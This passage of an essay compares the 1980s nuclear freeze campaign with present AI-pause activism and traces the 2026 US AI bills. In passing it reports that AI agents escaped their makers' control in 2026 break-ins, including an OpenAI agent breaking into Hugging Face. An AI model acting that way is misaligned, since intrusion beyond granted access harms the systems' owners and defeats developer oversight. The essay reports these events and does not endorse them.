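The freeze's first budget would be roughly $150,000 in today's money, close to what PauseAI UK spends, so a shortage of money at the start can't be the main difference. A lack of public agreement can't be either, at least for regulation in general. The freeze collected about 17 times as many signatures as AI campaigners have, though most of its signatures came from local petition drives and took more work to collect. Its crowds were at least 750 times as large. AI campaigners have been far better at finding people who agree than at getting them to turn up, as one would expect if the main thing they lacked were local organisation.

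The nuclear freeze campaign had advantages that its budget doesn't reflect. Peace organisations that had existed for decades adopted the proposal within months, and nearly all the large religious bodies later joined them. A freeze also needed the agreement of only two governments, and each already spent a great deal on counting the other's missiles. A ban on superintelligence would need the agreement of more governments and a way to inspect data centres.

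Lack of time is a weaker excuse for the AI campaigns than it first appears. The New York rally came two and a half years after Forsberg's speech, and Trippenbach and colleagues gave their verdict about as long after the pause letter.

Reagan's administration made the nuclear freeze campaign seem urgent by building more weapons and talking about fighting a nuclear war. Somebody joked that the campaign doubled in size every time he spoke. He also claimed that "foreign agents" had helped to start the campaign, which the FBI's own report didn't support. No politician has yet made PauseAI's cause seem as urgent.

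### Was it fear that brought people out?

Fear certainly played a part in the antinuclear movement. Helen Caldicott, an Australian paediatrician, toured the United States describing what a single warhead would do to the town she was speaking in, and thousands of activists traced their involvement to one of her talks. But someone interrupted one such speech to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?", and by 1984 the head of her own organisation, Physicians for Social Responsibility, thought the time for them had passed.

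*Scared stiff* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1986) argues that the nuclear freeze campaign attracted millions of people because it offered credible hope. By 1985, when a freeze no longer seemed likely, many of them had stopped taking part. The article also cites a 1983 study in which antinuclear activists thought nuclear war more likely than other people did and worried about it more, but were also more convinced that people could prevent it. This fits the research on fear and efficacy, although the activists may have gained that confidence by taking part, rather than taking part because they were confident.

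The 1982 freeze votes show that a mass movement needs little from the average person. Ranney (1983) found that mean turnout on the freeze proposals was 37.6%, slightly below the 40.2% for all referendums that year. The freeze won easily among people who had come to vote anyway, but it did not arouse the unusual interest some observers had predicted.

### *The Day After*

Trippenbach and colleagues count the television film *The Day After* as a success in mobilising the public. About 100 million people watched it when ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983, according to *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012).

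The research gives little support for the rest. For *Before and after the day after*, researchers telephoned random national samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after it. They also looked at calls and letters to the White House, Congress, ABC and antinuclear groups. Views on nuclear war and weapons hardly changed, and no new movement followed. Support for Reagan rose slightly, although many people had expected the film to damage his policies.

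A survey on the same night would miss an effect that took weeks, and most Americans already supported a freeze, so opinion had limited room to move. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned households two weeks before the film and again afterwards, and disputed the impression the opinion polls had given. But another before-and-after study, in the dissertation *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, found no effect from watching, though people who felt they had some control over politics were more likely to tune in. Anyone who simply compared viewers with non-viewers could therefore have mistaken attitudes that viewers already held for effects of the film.

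A bigger problem is that the film came out 17 months after the New York rally, which The Nation's *Remembering June 12* calls the high-water mark of the protests. The film can't have created the movement, and it didn't revive it. Meyer treats films like this one mainly as responses to an existing movement. A campaign on AI governance probably shouldn't rely on a frightening AI film to build a movement.

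### Was nuclear war different because of Hiroshima?

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that nuclear war was less abstract than superintelligence, because people in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through wartime bombing.

The cause may lie partly outside the message. After Hiroshima, nobody could doubt that the atomic bomb worked, but no AI system has destroyed a city. The break-ins of 2026 showed that AI agents could escape their makers' control, but nobody died.

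This explanation does not fit the freeze well, however. The largest rally was in New York, which was not bombed in the Second World War, and most Americans alive in 1982 had been born after 1945. Some veterans of that war did march, alongside students and film stars. Thirty-four years after Hiroshima, Kehler found that the arms race seemed abstract and distant to his neighbours. People now make the same complaint about superintelligence.

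Memory also changes too slowly to explain the timing. If it were the main cause, protest should have been strongest in the late 1940s and weakened as memories of the war faded. Instead, according to Meyer, the first wave of concern lasted only a few years, and later ones came and went with new weapons, failed treaties and alarming presidents. Hiroshima may have been necessary for a movement of that size, but it can't explain why a million people marched in 1982 and so few did in 1975.

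### Politics moved first

Trippenbach and colleagues expected American policy to favour faster development unless the public mobilised on a large scale. Policy began to shift even though the public had not mobilised on the scale of 1982.

The debate began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in hacking and cyberdefence. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the change as remarkable, and most visible among Trump officials who had spent months dismissing such risks. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed independent audits of large AI developers (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). On 21 July OpenAI admitted that its agent had broken into Hugging Face. The same day, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing models before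 release (Tech Policy Press, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so he must have been working on it before he heard the admission.

The extinction warnings that followed in September seem to have sped things up. On the 9th, the day after Coxon's post, Senator Chris Murphy wrote of companies in a race "to build a death machine first". Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on the 10th that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. By the 15th, five weeks before Irreplaceable's walkout, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). An existential-risk message can evidently reach senators directly, without a mass movement behind it.

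By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Could limit how fast capabilities grow |
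| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent organisations | Requires approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and let the government in effect ban AI research that runs without human oversight. That is surprisingly close to what about a hundred protesters demanded outside Anthropic in November, though there is no evidence that they influenced the sponsors. The government's power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would not start for 18 months.

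Voters may have influenced all this without marching. In a series Transformer published that week, Trahan argued that Democrats should deliver the guardrails voters were asking for, and the Republican Nathaniel Moran told his party to address voters' worries about AI if it wanted to win in 2028. Politicians can see a worry in the polls and may act on it before they lose a seat over it.

None of the three proposals is law. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Mass support might still decide whether a strong bill passes, because industry funders have the most to lose at that stage.

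The nuclear freeze campaign also shows the risks of that stage. The House passed a freeze resolution in 1983, the Senate rejected one, and Reagan won re-election in 1984 without negotiating a freeze. Wittner nevertheless credits the movement with pushing Reagan towards arms control, and in April 1982 Reagan began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." But Wittner is sympathetic to the movement, and Mikhail Gorbachev's arrival in 1985 makes it hard to tell how much the movement contributed. As Reagan talked more about arms control, it became harder to draw large crowds to protests. Meyer's account suggests that the AI marches will shrink if Congress passes one of the AI bills, even if the law is weak.
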